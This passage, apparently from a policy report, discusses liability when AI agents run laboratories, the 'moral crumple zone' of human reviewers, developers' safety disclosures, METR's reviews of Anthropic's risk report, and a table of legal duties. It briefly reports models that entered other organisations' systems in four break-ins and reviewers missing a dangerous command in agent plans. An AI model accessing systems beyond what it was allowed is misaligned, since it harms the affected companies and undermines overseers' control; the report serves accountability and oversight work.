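The main argument for making the developer pay is that it can run tests its customers can't, and can correct a fault for every customer at once. Only Anthropic could have run the tests that revealed how much its models had contributed to the problem. Suppose a flaw costs each of 500 laboratories $20,000 a year, or $10 million in total, and the developer could fix it for $1 million. No laboratory would pay $1 million to save $20,000 a year, even if it knew how to fix the model. But if the laboratories could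 recover their losses from the developer, the developer would save money by fixing the flaw.

By the same reasoning, the operator should sometimes bear the losses. If they came from faulty thermometers that each laboratory could replace for $500, charging the developer would take away the laboratories' reason to replace them. Making the developer pay for all losses could also lead it to ban laboratory work, including useful experiments that an operator could run safely.

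It therefore seems best for the operator to compensate the victim first and then recover money from the developer if the fault was in the model, so that the victim doesn't have to wait while the two companies argue. For this to work, the operator would need a complete record of the agent's actions, and the developer would have to preserve the version of the model involved so that an independent expert could rerun it. If the developer refused, a court could assume that the missing evidence would have counted against it, much as the EU's Directive allows for injured people. Small laboratories would also need insurance, since some couldn't pay a large claim before recovering the money.

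### When the supervisor becomes a scapegoat

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a machine they barely control. The term comes from the part of a car that crushes in a collision to protect the passengers. For example, a company may put someone in charge of an automated system, give them little control over it, and then blame them when it fails.

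A self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The backup driver, who had been looking at a phone, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation. Federal investigators had criticised Uber's safety practices, including its poor supervision of drivers, but prosecutors did not charge the company. The driver contributed to the death, but Uber had given her the tedious job of watching a car that usually drove itself.

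Laboratory reviewers could be in an even weaker position, because some hazards aren't visible in a plan. Most of the testers in Anthropic's coding study missed the dangerous command, and reviewers who get dozens of plans a day may do no better. If the reviewers carry the blame, a company can gain legal protection from a review that does almost nothing to prevent physical harm. It would then have less reason to pay for enforced limits, which might have prevented the accident.

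An investigator can judge a reviewer fairly by asking what other competent people would have done with the same information and time. The investigator could mix the faulty plan into a batch of ordinary ones and have ten of the reviewer's peers assess them all. If nine approved the faulty plan, the fault would lie mostly with whoever designed the review, but if nine rejected it, the reviewer would have more to explain. The peers shouldn't know about the accident, because a hazard is much easier to see once people know what it did.

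Reviewers should still face consequences if they approve plans without opening them or hide a known hazard, even in a badly designed system. Protecting reviewers completely would also make it easier for them to stop paying attention. But a reviewer should answer only for things they could have known and changed. In the Purolea case, the FDA addressed its letter to the company's owner and president, who had the power to change how the company worked.

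Anthropic treated its investigation as a "blameless postmortem", an engineering practice that looks for causes rather than someone to blame. It approached the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", even though Irregular had also contributed. This is a good way to start repairs, because the parties don't have to agree on fault first, but it doesn't settle who should compensate the companies whose systems the models entered.

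### What developers disclose

Operators can choose a safer agent only if they know how developers tested each one. The 2025 AI Agent Index, a survey by researchers at Cambridge, MIT and other universities, examined what the developers of 30 prominent agents had made public. It found no results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 agents, and no information about testing by outsiders for 23. Developers had published safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four of the 13 most autonomous agents.

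Those figures cover only what developers had published by the end of 2025. Some developers may have tested more than they disclosed, and some have published more since. The survey covered chat, browser and business agents, not systems that run laboratories. Even so, the published information is a poor starting point for a laboratory that wants to buy an agent. The laboratory would need more than test results for the underlying model.

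Outside reviewers can sometimes see more, on terms the developer has agreed to. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, has published two reviews of a risk report that Anthropic wrote in August 2026. The October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but did neither.

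The second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, had better terms. Anthropic also shared extensive non-public data for this review. The company could remove confidential information, but METR could disclose that it had done so and say whether the missing material affected the findings. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

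Anthropic has also signed an agreement for METR to investigate the four break-ins, with access to records and to employees, who may share confidential information. Ordinary customers have no general right to a similar investigation if they suspect a model caused an accident, so a laboratory would be wise to ask for that right in its contract before connecting the agent to any equipment.

### Duties and records

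The table shows the status of the main duties as of December 2026. The status applies to the duty, not the records, because some of the records are useful but not compulsory.

| Who | Duty | Record to keep | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Design high-risk systems so that people can oversee and stop them | Technical documents, test results and automatic logs | EU law, from December 2027 or August 2028 |
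| Developer | Compensate people injured by a defective product | Every released version, with its tests and updates | EU law, for products marketed after 9 December 2026 |
| Developer | For the largest developers, publish safety plans and report critical incidents | Published plan and incident reports | Law in California; law in New York from January 2027 |
| Developer | Tell organisations when a model has entered their systems | Dated notice, with the relevant logs | US government demand; legal force unclear |
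| Developer | Let independent experts test the agent and publish their findings | Terms of access, findings and a list of redactions | Proposal; some developers do it voluntarily |
| Operator | Give oversight of high-risk systems to trained people with authority to act | Training records, refusals and at least six months of logs | EU law, from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Operator | In drug manufacturing, review AI-written procedures and validate the process | Signed reviews and validation reports | US law |
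| Operator | Keep language models out of critical decisions in drug manufacturing | List of each model's uses | Proposal, in the EU's draft Annex 22 |
| Operator | Approve every plan and all its code before an autonomous laboratory starts | Approved version, with the reviewer's name | Proposal by Tobias and Wahab |
| Operator | Measure how many errors the reviewers catch | Results of tests with planted errors | Proposal |
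| Regulator | Inspect drug manufacturers and follow up violations | Inspection findings and warning letters | US law |
| Regulator | Collect near misses along with the number of uneventful runs | Shared incident database | Proposal |
| User | Show that a model is credible before using its results to support a drug's safety or quality | Credibility plan and report | FDA draft guidance |
| User | Have a result replicated before relying on it in a critical decision | The other laboratory's data and analysis | Proposal |
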